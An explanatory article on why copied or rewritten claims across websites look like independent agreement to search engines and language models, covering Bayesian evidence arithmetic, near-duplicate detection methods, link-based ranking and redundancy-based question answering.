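# How copied claims across websites look like independent agreement to search engines and language models

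## Why copies of a claim are not separate evidence

Apparent consensus is the agreement one sees by counting how many pages state a claim, without asking how many people found it out. On the web these two numbers can differ greatly, because hundreds of sites may reprint or reword a single press release or news-agency story. A reader who searches for the claim then finds page after page in agreement. The same problem affects search engines and language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of web text. Ludwig Wittgenstein described the mistake in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), with a man who buys several copies of the morning paper "to assure himself that what it said was true".

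Wittgenstein imagines someone who is unsure of a train's departure time and tries to check it by recalling a page of the timetable. He objects that the remembered page needs testing as much as the remembered time does, because justification "consists in appealing to something independent". Buying a second copy of a newspaper to check a story fails for the same reason, since the copy would carry the same words whether the story were true or false. A footnote in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that combines many indicators into one probability of consciousness, adds a less clear-cut case. A man buys two different newspapers that both took their story from one wire service, an agency that sells its reports to many outlets. He has more evidence than if he had bought one paper twice, but less than if each paper had done its own reporting.

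### Terms

A report is a page, article or document that states a given claim, and its origin is the person or body that gathered the information behind it. Five reports may have five origins or only one. Reports are independent when their origins gathered their information separately. A near-duplicate repeats another text almost word for word, with small edits such as a new headline or a missing credit line. A rewrite repeats the content in new wording, now often produced by a language model. A copy chain is a series of reports linked by copying. Corroboration is the support that another independent report adds to a claim.

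*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a study of copied news, distinguishes four things that counting pages conflates: textual similarity, dependence, independence and truth. Textual similarity is how closely the words on two pages match, which a computer can measure. Dependence means that one report derives from another, and the wording gives only clues to that history. Independence requires more than the absence of copying, because two outlets can print the same press release without seeing each other's page, and two liars can agree on a story beforehand. Truth is a separate matter, since ten independent reports can share an error and a lone report can be right.

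Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives an example in which differently worded arguments depend on the same source. (A Sybil attack is the creation of many identities by one participant.) Three analysts predict that a firm will default. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments that all rely on one credit-rating report. The second group's wording may well be more varied than the first's. Independent sources can also produce nearly identical text, as when two people time the same eclipse separately and publish almost the same figures.

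Bara proves that no procedure that uses only the reports can tell, in general, whether they came from copying or separate inquiry. Both can produce the same set of texts, but they justify different beliefs. Telling them apart requires some provenance, meaning a record of where the information came from.

### What five agreeing sites are worth

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it, so its odds are 1 to 9. A site that checks for itself reports the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

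Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4 five times, a factor of 1,024, which raises the probability to about 99%. This multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning what one site reported would not help predict what another will report. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Independent sites still tend to agree, but only because they have all looked into the same fact.

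If the other four sites instead copy the first without checking the claim, their reports add no evidence. Once the first site has reported the claim, each copier repeats it with probability 1 whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 31%, even with four hundred copiers.

Real sites often fall between these extremes. Suppose each later site copies the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise checks the claim itself. If the claim is true, a later site agrees with the first with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the claim is false, it agrees with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. Each later report has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.84, or about 1.14. Four of them have a combined ratio of 1.71, and multiplying by the first site's ratio of 4 gives 6.82. The probability that the claim is true is then about 43%, whereas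 treating all five sites as independent would give 99%.

The effective number of sources is the number of independent reports that would provide as much evidence as a group of agreeing sites. It equals the logarithm of the group's combined likelihood ratio divided by the logarithm of the ratio for one independent report. The formula uses logarithms because the ratios of independent reports multiply, so their logarithms add. If five agreeing sites have a combined ratio of 6.82 and one independent report has a ratio of 4, the effective number is log 6.82 / log 4, or about 1.4.

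| Chance that a later site copies | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 99% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 43% | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 33% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 1 |

Sites that copy only half the time lose more than half of their combined weight as evidence. The table also shows that this weight depends heavily on how often the sites copy, which someone reading five web pages doesn't know, because the pages would look the same in all five rows.

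Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, with particular attention to numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If k estimates each have error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], which approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as k grows. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies this limit to scientific trials that share a method. At a correlation of only 0.1, it puts the ceiling at about ten independent trials, whether one runs 100 trials or 1,000.

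The website example has no such ceiling. Each additional site adds about a tenth of an independent report, however many sites there already are, because one in five checked the claim itself and could have disagreed. In Clemen and Winkler's case, the estimates share part of their error, and averaging cannot remove a shared error. The same is true of a hundred reporters who each call the same misinformed press officer, however careful they are.

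Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much weight agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source should get. In their example, the source sends out three reports, each correct 65% of the time, and all three agree. If the reports err independently, they weigh as much as three independent reports. At a correlation of 0.3 they weigh as much as 1.70 independent reports, at 0.6 as much as 1.27, and verbatim copies weigh exactly as much as one. Counting each source once is therefore right for verbatim copies but discards some evidence when the reports are not exact copies.

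Bara formally defines the limiting case, in which a further report Z adds nothing to the reports R already at hand, as I(Θ; Z | R) = 0. Here Θ is the unknown fact and I measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ once R is known. Reports with a common origin can still add information. Two newspapers may use different paragraphs of one agency story, and a reader of both learns more than a reader of either. But all the reports derived from one piece of evidence cannot together contain more information about the fact than that evidence did.

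People sometimes check a claim before copying it. Suppose an editor prints every true agency story and, by making some calls, screens out half of the false ones. A reprint in that paper has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, which is worth half an independent report on the scale above. This figure holds only if the reader would also have noticed the editor rejecting the story, and a web search returns the pages that carried the story without listing the papers that rejected it.

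### Copying in the news

Metales and colleagues measured how much of the news is repeated across outlets. They drew 200,000 English articles at random from CC-News, a public collection of news pages, covering 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. They split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences, and linked two articles from different outlets when the sequences they shared made up an estimated 60% or more of all the distinct sequences in the pair. This linked 37,705 articles (18.9%) to a near-duplicate at another outlet. The linked articles formed 12,243 copy chains, of which 7,550 spanned two outlets and 165 spanned more than ten.

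The true share of copied articles is higher than the measured 18.9%. The sample held only about 28% of the collection, so the matching copies of many articles were missing from it. The program also relies on matching wording. When the team made copies to test this, the program linked 92% of the reprints they had trimmed the way client newspapers trim agency copy, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. False links, which came from shared boilerplate such as login pages, inflate the share, but not by much. When the team deleted every line that recurred in at least 20 articles, 97% of the links in their labelled sample were sound and the overall share stayed at 18.9%.

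To find out what lay behind the links, the team labelled 150 of the linked pairs by kind.

| Kind of dependence | What the two outlets had in common | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | The same news-agency story | 52 |
| Shared ownership | Titles of one media group using each other's content | 40 |
| Syndication | Licensed material from outside the agencies, such as columns | 22 |
| Press release | The same release or statement | 8 |
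| Aggregation | One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| Detector error | Boilerplate, or different stories | 27 |

These proportions are rough. An AI assistant drafted the labels from the titles and opening text, and it could see the program's similarity score. Two of the three authors then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts or each other's answers. They gave the same label to 84 pairs and agreed on all 100 about whether there was any real dependence. So the split between kinds of dependence is less certain than the finding that most links reflect actual copying.

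A casual reader might recognise wire copy as one story in many places. Shared ownership and syndication together account for slightly more pairs than wire copy (62 against 52), and those pairs are no more independent. This kind of measurement misses looser borrowing altogether. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers by Lewis and colleagues, in which most articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material. The CC-News articles also date from before language models made rewriting nearly effortless, which is another reason to treat 18.9% as a minimum. Many newsrooms have long followed a two-source rule, which counts independent sources regardless of how many publications have carried the story.

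### Where repetition enters

When ranking pages, Google counts links and references from other prominent websites as a sign of quality, and generally as a good indication that the information is trustworthy. PageRank, a method that scores pages by the links between them, has been part of the system since the company launched. A site that copies a story and links to the original therefore adds to the original's standing without having checked anything. Repetition also affects the answer boxes above the results. In 2022 Google announced that it was comparing the highlighted answer with other high-quality pages to see whether there was a consensus, which it defined as several such sources agreeing on the same fact. It did not mention checking where those sources had got the fact. Google says it also limits repetition by showing only the most relevant of several very similar pages, generally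 listing no more than two pages from one site among the top results, and trying to rank original reporting above pages that merely cite it. A rewrite on a different site can get past the first two rules, and the third depends on recognising which page was the original.

In pretraining, a language model processes a very large collection of text and learns to predict each next word from the words before it. Each time a sentence occurs, training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that sentence more probable. A sentence that occurs a hundred times produces a hundred adjustments, whether one person wrote it or a hundred did. Developers remove much of the repetition beforehand, usually to avoid wasting computation, in a step called deduplication. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its deduplication removed 53.2% of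 the web documents because the same address had already appeared, then 14.9% of the remainder as exact copies or empty pages. The second step catches one news article on several newspapers' sites. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose pretraining text came mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its deduplication also removed near-duplicates, such as documents on several domains that differ only in their headers or footers. These steps compare web addresses or wording and don't trace where a document's information came from, so twenty rewrites of one press release would go into training as twenty documents.

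Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step when a user asks a question. The system fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt, the text the model processes before it answers, and the model composes a reply from them. Google says that AI Overviews and AI Mode, the generated answers in its search engine, work this way. Its ordinary ranking systems choose the pages, and the model also sends out a set of related queries. Copies that rank well enough can therefore reach the model, and the related queries may retrieve the same story several times. Many other systems search a company's private documents. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, points out that standard retrievers rank passages by relevance without checking whether any are identical, so one passage can fill several places in the prompt. Schelpe, whose company has its own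 deduplication software, found that removing exact copies shrank a clean academic collection of 22.2 million passages by 0.16%, and a small collection of Wikipedia revisions, successive versions of papers and question-and-answer pages by 24%. Neither figure includes rewrites. The copies appear in the prompt as separate passages, and experiments since 2023 have tested how far they sway the answer.

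## Duplicate pages and related links in web search, from 1997

Copied pages first troubled search engines because storing the same text many times wastes space and one document can fill a list of results. According to *Web search basics* (2009), a textbook chapter, some estimates suggest that as many as 40% of web pages duplicate other pages. Many of these copies are legitimate, such as a second copy of an archive that stays available when a server fails. A program can find exact copies with little computation by turning the characters of each page into a short number, called a fingerprint, and looking for equal fingerprints. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, so this method misses a reprint with a new date or logo.

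In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Broder, Glassman and colleagues described a method for finding duplicate pages even when the copies have small edits. They ran it on 30 million pages collected by AltaVista, then a major search engine.

### Shingles and hashed minimums

The method cuts a text into overlapping runs of consecutive words, which Broder and colleagues called shingles. For example, "The old bridge will close on Monday" and "The old bridge will close on Friday" each contain five three-word shingles. They share the first four ("the old bridge", "old bridge will", "bridge will close" and "will close on") and differ in the fifth.

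The resemblance of two texts, also known as their Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct shingles found in both divided by the number found in either:

r(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

Here S(A) is the set of shingles in text A. The two sentences share four of six shingles, so their resemblance is 0.67. Resemblance ranges from 0 for texts with no shingles in common to 1 for identical texts. The 60% threshold in the study of copied news articles above applies to this measure.

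Storing every shingle of every page would take too much space, so search engines keep a small sample. MinHash does this with a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any text into an effectively random number), which assigns a number to each shingle. The program keeps only the smallest number for each page, then repeats the process with other hash functions. The table shows this for the two sentences, using three functions and invented numbers.

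| Shingle | Sentence | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old bridge | both | 52 | 17 | 88 |
| old bridge will | both | 31 | 64 | 45 |
| bridge will close | both | 76 | 29 | 60 |
| will close on | both | 14 | 83 | 37 |
| close on Monday | Monday only | 67 | 41 | 9 |
| close on Friday | Friday only | 43 | 58 | 72 |
| **Smallest, Monday sentence** | | 14 | 17 | 9 |
| **Smallest, Friday sentence** | | 14 | 17 | 37 |

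The minimums agree for two of the three functions, so the estimated resemblance is 0.67. The estimate works because the smallest of the six numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the six shingles. The two sentences have the same minimum if that number belongs to one of the four shared shingles, and different minimums if it belongs to "close on Monday" or "close on Friday", which each appear in only one sentence. The chance of agreement is therefore 4/6, which equals the resemblance.

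Three functions give only a crude estimate, and this one was exact by luck. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) used 84 functions in *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages*. With 84, the estimate for these sentences would typically be within about 0.05 of the true value. The 1997 run instead kept one in 25 of each page's ten-word shingles.

Comparing every pair of 30 million pages would have taken about a quadrillion comparisons. Broder and colleagues instead sorted all the sampled shingles, so that the program only had to compare pages with a shingle in common. It linked two pages when their resemblance reached 50% and put all pages connected through such links into one cluster. Two pages in a cluster may therefore have little in common, just as successive drafts of a paper resemble each other but the hundredth may look nothing like the first.

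Resemblance measures wording, which is a poor guide to what a text claims. "From Monday, traffic cannot cross the old bridge" makes the same claim as the Monday sentence in different words. The two share only one of ten distinct shingles, "the old bridge", so their resemblance is 0.1. The Friday sentence contradicts the Monday one, yet their resemblance is 0.67.

### SimHash

Moses Charikar's SimHash, from 2002, reduces a page to a string of bits called a fingerprint, so that similar pages get similar fingerprints. A program first lists the page's features, which may be its words, and gives each one a weight. A hash function turns each feature into a code of, say, 64 zeros and ones. The program keeps 64 totals, one for each position in the code. It adds the feature's weight to a total if the code has a 1 in that position and subtracts the weight if it has a 0. After processing every feature,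 the program turns each positive total into a 1 in the fingerprint and every other total into a 0.

Suppose the codes have only four bits and every word weighs 1. The six words that the bridge sentences share might give totals of +2, −2, +2 and 0. If the code for "Monday" is 1010, the totals become +3, −3, +3 and −1, and the fingerprint is 1010. If the code for "Friday" is 0111, they become +1, −1, +3 and +1, and the fingerprint is 1011. The fingerprints differ in only one bit because the six shared words add the same amounts to both sets of totals. When the features are single words, their order has no effect, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same fingerprint.

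Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, tested SimHash at Google on 8 billion pages, with 64-bit fingerprints. They treated two pages as near-duplicates when their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. Searching for every possible near match would be slow, because 41,664 fingerprints differ from a given one in exactly three bits. One of their designs instead divides the 64 bits into six blocks. Three differing bits can affect at most three blocks, so at least three blocks must match exactly. There are 20 ways to choose three blocks out of six, so the program keeps 20 copies of the list, each sorted by a different choice. A lookup in one copy returns about eight candidates to check instead of 8 billion.

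At the three-bit limit, precision and recall were both near 0.75, meaning that about one flagged pair in four was not a near-duplicate and the program missed about one near-duplicate pair in four. Manku and colleagues estimated both figures from pairs whose fingerprints differed by at most ten bits, so the recall figure leaves out any copies whose fingerprints differed by more.

### How much of the web was duplicated

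Broder and colleagues found 12.3 million of their 30 million pages, or 41%, in clusters with at least one other page. Of these, 5.3 million were in clusters of identical documents. Fetterly and colleagues repeated the measurement on 150.8 million pages that they downloaded from November 2002, and reported that 29.2% were near-duplicates. Their figure leaves out one page per cluster as the original, while the 41% counts every page in a cluster. Leaving out the originals gives 29% for both studies, and counting every page gives 41% for the 1997 study and 38% for the later one.

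The two studies also set different thresholds. The 1997 program linked pages with at least 50% resemblance. The later program grouped each page's 84 minimums into six sets of 14, and linked two pages only if at least two whole sets agreed. For two pages with resemblance r, a set agrees with probability r¹⁴, which is 49% at a resemblance of 0.95 but only 4% at 0.8. The program therefore caught almost 90% of pairs at 0.95 and 2.6% at 0.8. A looser threshold would have found more copying in the later collection, possibly much more. A stricter test, which required all six sets to match, classed 22.2% of the pages as virtually identical to others.

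Pages that were near-duplicates one week were very likely to still be near-duplicates ten weeks later, so a crawler (the program that collects pages for a search engine) could safely revisit one copy and put off revisiting the others.

Comparing whole pages can miss copied sentences. In the same collection, the team found spam pages from a handful of German web servers. A program had assembled them from a large stock of well-formed German sentences, so each page could be a new combination even though every sentence in it was copied. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) therefore developed ways to find copied phrases within pages that differ overall.

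### Copies on one site and on different sites

Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, compared shingling and SimHash on 1.6 billion pages from Google's crawler, after Google had removed exact duplicates. Both methods used 48 bytes per page. Since nobody could find every true near-duplicate among so many pages, Henzinger tuned SimHash to return about as many correct pairs as shingling, then compared their precision. A human judge examined 1,910 pairs that shingling flagged and 1,872 that SimHash flagged.

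| | Shingling | SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all pairs | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Precision, both pages on one site | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Precision, pages on different sites | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Share of flagged pairs on different sites | 8% | 26% |

Both methods did poorly within a site because pages on one site often share a template and differ only in the main item. Shingling flagged many pairs of records from a genetic database that differed only in 10 to 30 consecutive words. SimHash flagged pairs of pages from a British business directory that shared about 1,000 words and differed in little besides a phone number. The two methods did equally well on pairs from different sites and equally badly on pairs from the same site. SimHash scored higher overall mainly because it flagged more pairs from different sites. Henzinger then used SimHash to filter the pairs that shingling had found, which raised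 precision to 0.79 and kept 79% of the correct pairs.

Most of the cross-site pairs, including 406 of the 479 from SimHash, were pages that differed only in a web address, so the high scores across sites don't show that these methods are good at finding copied articles. The pages were typically "parked" domains, where a seller puts the same advertisement on every domain name it has for sale. Henzinger's standard for a correct pair was also strict, allowing only differences in such things as timestamps, visitor counts and addresses, so an agency story that two newspapers had cut to different lengths would not qualify. *Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near Duplicate Detection* (2021) uses a looser definition from earlier work by Bernstein and Zobel, under which two pages are near-duplicates if a searcher would get the same information from both for any reasonable query. This definition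 is closer to what a reader needs when counting pages that agree.

### Links as votes

Search engines use links to judge a page's quality, and a copied page repeats the original's links. Manku and colleagues recommended that crawlers ignore near-duplicate pages and their outgoing links. They also listed better PageRank scores as a benefit of removing mirrored sites, since the copies' links would otherwise be counted along with the original's.

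PageRank treats a link as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. In its usual form, the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The constant d is usually 0.85. The score is the share of time that a tireless reader would spend on p if they followed a random link 85% of the time and jumped to a random page otherwise. The average page scores 1/N.

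The formula doesn't account for who owns the pages. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N. Suppose its owner creates 100 more pages with no incoming links, each with a single link to the first page. Each new page scores 0.15/N and passes on 85% of that, so the first page's score rises to 12.9/N, or 86 times what it was. If the first page links only to those 100 pages, they pass part of its score back to it, and its score rises to about 46/N, some 310 times the original. Reprints that link to their source have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

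*Improved Algorithms for Topic Distillation in a Hyperlinked Environment* (Bharat and Henzinger, 1998) dealt with this problem in a different ranking algorithm, Jon Kleinberg's. For each query, Kleinberg's algorithm takes the top results from a search engine, adds pages that link to them or that they link to, and computes two scores for each page. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. The algorithm already ignored links between pages on the same host (the part of a web address such as www.example.com), but if 100 pages on one host linked to a page on another host, it counted all 100 links.

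Bharat and Henzinger assumed, for simplicity, that each host has a single author. If k pages on one host link to the same page on another, each link gets a weight of 1/k when the algorithm adds up the authority score. A hundred links from pages with equal hub scores then count as much as one. A similar rule limits the hub score of a page that links to many pages on a single host. The weighting removed the distortion in every case where they had encountered it. In a test on 28 queries, the weighting alone improved results appreciably, and its best combination with an analysis of the pages' text raised precision among the top ten results by at least 45%.

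The weighting fails when one author uses many hosts. Someone who moves 100 linking pages to 100 host names gets a weight of 1 for each, and host names under a domain one already owns are free. Fetterly and colleagues found a cluster of 91,207 near-identical pornographic pages under 53,532 host names, all of which led to two machines. Had those pages linked to one target, the 1/k rule would have counted 53,532 votes. Software can also produce this effect without anyone intending to mislead. Bharat and Henzinger mention Hypernews, a program that turned discussion-group messages into web pages and inserted a link to its own site, so those links didn't reflect anyone's opinion of the site.

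### Hilltop and the test for affiliation

In *When Experts Agree* (2001), Bharat and Mihaila presented Hilltop, a ranking algorithm that tried to recognise common ownership across hosts. Hilltop relies on "expert" pages, which are lists of links to many unconnected sites on a topic. To qualify, a page had to link to a minimum number of unaffiliated hosts, for example five. Bharat and Mihaila selected 2.5 million experts from AltaVista's pages of April 1999, which numbered about 140 million.

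For each query, Hilltop takes the 200 or so best-matching experts and collects the pages they link to. A page can appear in the results only if it has links from at least two experts that are not affiliated with each other or with the page. When two affiliated experts link to the same page, Hilltop drops the lower-scoring link. The page's score is the sum of the remaining links' scores. If there are too few experts on a topic, Hilltop returns nothing.

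Hilltop treats two hosts as affiliated if their IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, have the same first three of four parts, as with 192.0.2.10 and 192.0.2.77. It also treats them as affiliated if their names have the same last part before a generic ending like ".com" or ".co.uk", as with www.ibm.com and ibm.co.mx. If A is affiliated with B and B with C, Hilltop treats A and C as affiliated too.

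The table applies the rules to a page with 100 incoming links, assuming that all the linking pages have equal scores and would count as experts. The last column gives the number of separate opinions the links represent.

| Where the 100 links come from | Plain count | 1/k weighting | Hilltop | Separate opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on one host | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One owner's subdomains, such as a.example.com | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
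| One owner's domain names on a single server | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| One owner's domain names, spread over many hosting companies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Unrelated owners whose hosting company gives them neighbouring addresses | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Unrelated owners who all copied one list of links | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

A page with a 1 in Hilltop's column would drop out of the results, because Hilltop requires two unaffiliated experts. Bharat and Mihaila recognised that their test could count independent sites with the same hosting provider as one, and accepted this because they preferred to err on the side of caution. They did not discuss owners who deliberately evade the test. Under their definition, an owner could do so just by using unrelated domain names and several hosting companies, since neither an IP address nor a domain name shows who pays for a site.

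Copied lists of links are harder to detect, because checking who owns the pages doesn't reveal the copying. Two unconnected enthusiasts may have borrowed their links from the same older page, much as newspapers with different owners print the same agency story. Finding this kind of copying requires comparing the contents of the lists, including any mistakes they share, as later work on copy detection does.

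In *Hilltop*, an earlier report on the same system, Bharat and Mihaila compared Hilltop with commercial search engines in August 1999. In one test, it put an organisation's home page first for about 87% of queries, against 80% for Google. In the other, on 25 broad topics, 77% of its top ten results were relevant, against 79% for Google. The affiliation rules evidently did little harm to the results, but neither test examined whether the rules had caught commonly owned sites.

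### Consensus as a stated signal

In August 2022, Google announced a consensus check that compares the contents of pages. It applies to callouts, the few words that Google may show in larger type above a featured snippet (a box that quotes one web page). For a query about how long sunlight takes to reach the earth, the callout read "8 and ⅓ minutes". A language model called the Multitask Unified Model can compare the pages "even if sources use different words or concepts to describe the same thing".

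Such a model can recognise that the two Monday sentences about the bridge agree, which shingling cannot. If it doesn't check whether one was a rewrite of the other, the rewrite adds to the consensus. This matters little for the sunlight answer, which anyone can check by dividing the distance to the sun by the speed of light, but more for a claim about a company or a local accident, where every high-quality page may depend on one agency story. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, told Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, that the check would be hard to game because featured snippets come from top results. Using top results makes it harder for a network of obscure sites to manufacture a consensus, but it doesn't help when reputable sites repeat a claim from the same source.

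The announcement is about the accuracy of callouts. It contains no statement that a page ranks higher for agreeing with others, although some outsiders drew that conclusion. Marie Haynes, in *Ep.247* (2022), a newsletter about search rankings, told readers that Google would "promote content from reliable sources that aligns with general consensus". Bharat had moved to Google by 2001, but that is not evidence that Google adopted Hilltop. As described earlier, Google's ordinary ranking systems also choose the pages behind its AI-written summaries, but outsiders can only infer how much links or agreement between pages contribute to that choice.

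The same announcement did include ownership information for readers. The "About this result" panel, which opens from a menu beside each search result, would now show how widely a source circulates and whether another entity owns the company behind it. Google also extended its warnings about data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. It already advised people to check back later when a story was developing quickly, and would now display a notice when its systems had little confidence in the overall quality of the results.

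## Counting agreement among websites and detecting copiers, from 2001

Around 2001, while search companies were removing duplicate pages, some researchers began using repetition on the web to answer questions automatically. Programs of the time had trouble with sentences that gave an answer indirectly, such as one describing John Wilkes Booth as the man who ended Lincoln's life. But among billions of pages, some were bound to contain "John Wilkes Booth killed Abraham Lincoln", which a program could match to the question "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?" with almost no grammatical analysis.

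Repetition could also help when no page stated the answer plainly. Banko, Brill and colleagues (2002), in *AskMSR*, imagined a program that looks for how many times Björn Borg won Wimbledon and finds four sentences that mention Borg, the tournament and a number. Three contain a 5 and one contains a 37. The program can't interpret the sentences, but it can still choose 5, the correct answer, because it appears most often. This works if the writers got their figures separately, because separate mistakes rarely produce the same wrong number. If three of the four sentences came from one writer, the count would show only which sentence people had copied most.

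### AskMSR

Banko, Brill and their colleagues at Microsoft Research built a system on this idea and called it AskMSR. It turned each question into several web searches. For the Lincoln question, it looked for the exact phrases "killed Abraham Lincoln" and "Abraham Lincoln was killed by", and also for pages containing all the question's words in any order. As Brill, Lin and colleagues (2001) explain in *Data-Intensive Question Answering*, it then took the page summaries that Google returned, up to 100 for each search, and scored every run of one, two or three words in them:

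score of a phrase = Σ (weight of the search that found the summary), over all summaries containing the phrase

If an exact search had a weight of 5 and the loose search a weight of 1, a phrase found in three summaries from the exact search and four from the loose one would score 3 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 19. Hand-written filters then favoured phrases of the right type, such as numbers for "How many" questions, and finally the system joined overlapping fragments into longer answers.

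The program counted a phrase only once per summary, so a page couldn't raise a phrase's score by repeating it. But ten sites with the same article could raise the score, unless Google had already filtered out the copies. Brill and colleagues defined redundancy as "multiple, differently phrased, answer occurrences", but the program didn't check that the phrasing differed when it counted.

The team entered AskMSR in the 2001 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each system gave up to five ranked answers to each of 500 questions. It earned 1 point for a question if its top answer was right, 1/2 if the first right answer came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank. AskMSR scored 0.434, which put it sixth, when answers only had to be right, and 0.347 when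 it also had to name a supporting document from the conference's own collection. That collection had fewer than a million documents, and only 138 of the 500 questions had ten or more documents with a correct answer, so the team had turned to the web, where answers are repeated more often.

A later version scored 0.507 on the previous year's questions and had a right answer among its top five for 61% of them. In *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, Brill, Dumais and Banko removed its parts one at a time to see what each contributed. The score fell to 0.416 without the filters and to 0.450 with only the loose search. A version with the loose search, the tally and the joining step, but no filters, still scored 0.338, which only one entrant that year had beaten in the short-answer class. Counting therefore accounted for much of the system's score, but hand-written knowledge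 of what an answer looks like also added a good deal.

The web later grew enough to make part of the system unnecessary. When *Web-based Question Answering* (2015) retested the system on new questions, the special search phrases no longer helped, but deeper analysis of the questions and summaries did.

### Whether more pages always helped

If agreement is evidence, reading more pages should improve the answers. Dumais, Banko and colleagues (2002), in *Web Question Answering*, found that accuracy improved greatly as AskMSR analysed more passages, but dipped slightly at the largest numbers. They suggested that results from the loose search were swamping those from the exact ones. Azari, Horvitz and colleagues (2003), in *Web-Based Question Answering*, report that a group led by Charles Clarke found that more passages helped in some cases but not in others.

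*An Exploration of the Principles Underlying Redundancy-Based Factoid Question Answering* (Lin, 2007) tested the explanation with Aranea, a rebuilt version of AskMSR. Lin used only the loose search, so there were no exact results to outnumber, but the dip still appeared. With Google, the mean reciprocal rank peaked at 0.436 with about 200 summaries and fell to 0.405 with 1,000. With Teoma, another search engine of the time, it fell from 0.488 to 0.474. Lin's explanation was that lower-ranked summaries are less relevant, so phrases that are merely common accumulate and overtake the answer.

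The full system scored 0.537 with both engines, 0.508 with Teoma alone and 0.495 with Google alone. Lin attributed the gain to quality, because two engines supply more top-ranked results than one. Fewer than 5% of the page addresses from the two engines overlapped. Comparing addresses can't show whether the pages had separate origins, because one agency story on two newspapers' sites has two addresses. None of these experiments measured how many of the agreeing pages were copies of each other.

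### Mentions as draws from an urn

A tally ranks answers but does not give the probability that the top one is correct. Downey, Etzioni and Soderland (2005), in *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction*, proposed a way to calculate it. They worked on programs that collect facts from the web with simple patterns. In one of their examples, a program infers from the phrase "cities such as Boston, Los Angeles, and Seattle" that Boston is a city. Patterns also produce errors, so the program has to decide which results to accept.

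Their model treats each mention as a ball drawn at random from an urn and then put back. Every ball has a label, such as "Boston", and some labels are errors. Correct labels tend to appear on more balls than errors do. In the simplest version, each correct label has the same chance p of coming up on any draw, and each error has a smaller chance q. After n draws, the odds that a label drawn k times is correct are approximately

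(number of correct labels / number of errors) × (p/q)^k × e^(−n(p − q))

Suppose there are 1,000 correct labels and 2,000 errors, and that in 10,000 draws each correct label comes up 8 times on average and each error once. A label drawn once then has a 0.4% chance of being correct. The chance rises to 19% for a label drawn three times, 65% for four and 94% for five. These probabilities depend on the sample size. In 20,000 draws, each correct label comes up 16 times on average and each error twice, so a label drawn five times has only a 1.3% chance of being correct.

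The formula multiplies the odds by p/q, here 8, for every mention, which is valid only if the draws are independent. If four sites copied their list of cities from a fifth, the five mentions amount to one draw, and the probability is close to 0.4% instead of 94%. The model describes errors made by a program misreading unrelated pages better than mistakes that people pass on. With labelled training examples, the model did about as well as two standard methods, support vector machines and logistic regression.

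### TruthFinder

Plain counting also gives every site equal weight. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a search for the height of Mount Everest in which the most common figure was 29,035 feet, while Wikipedia had 29,029, which the survey treats as correct. A method that gave more weight to reliable sites could choose 29,029. But nobody has a list of reliable sites, so the program must work out from the same data which sites to trust and which claims to believe.

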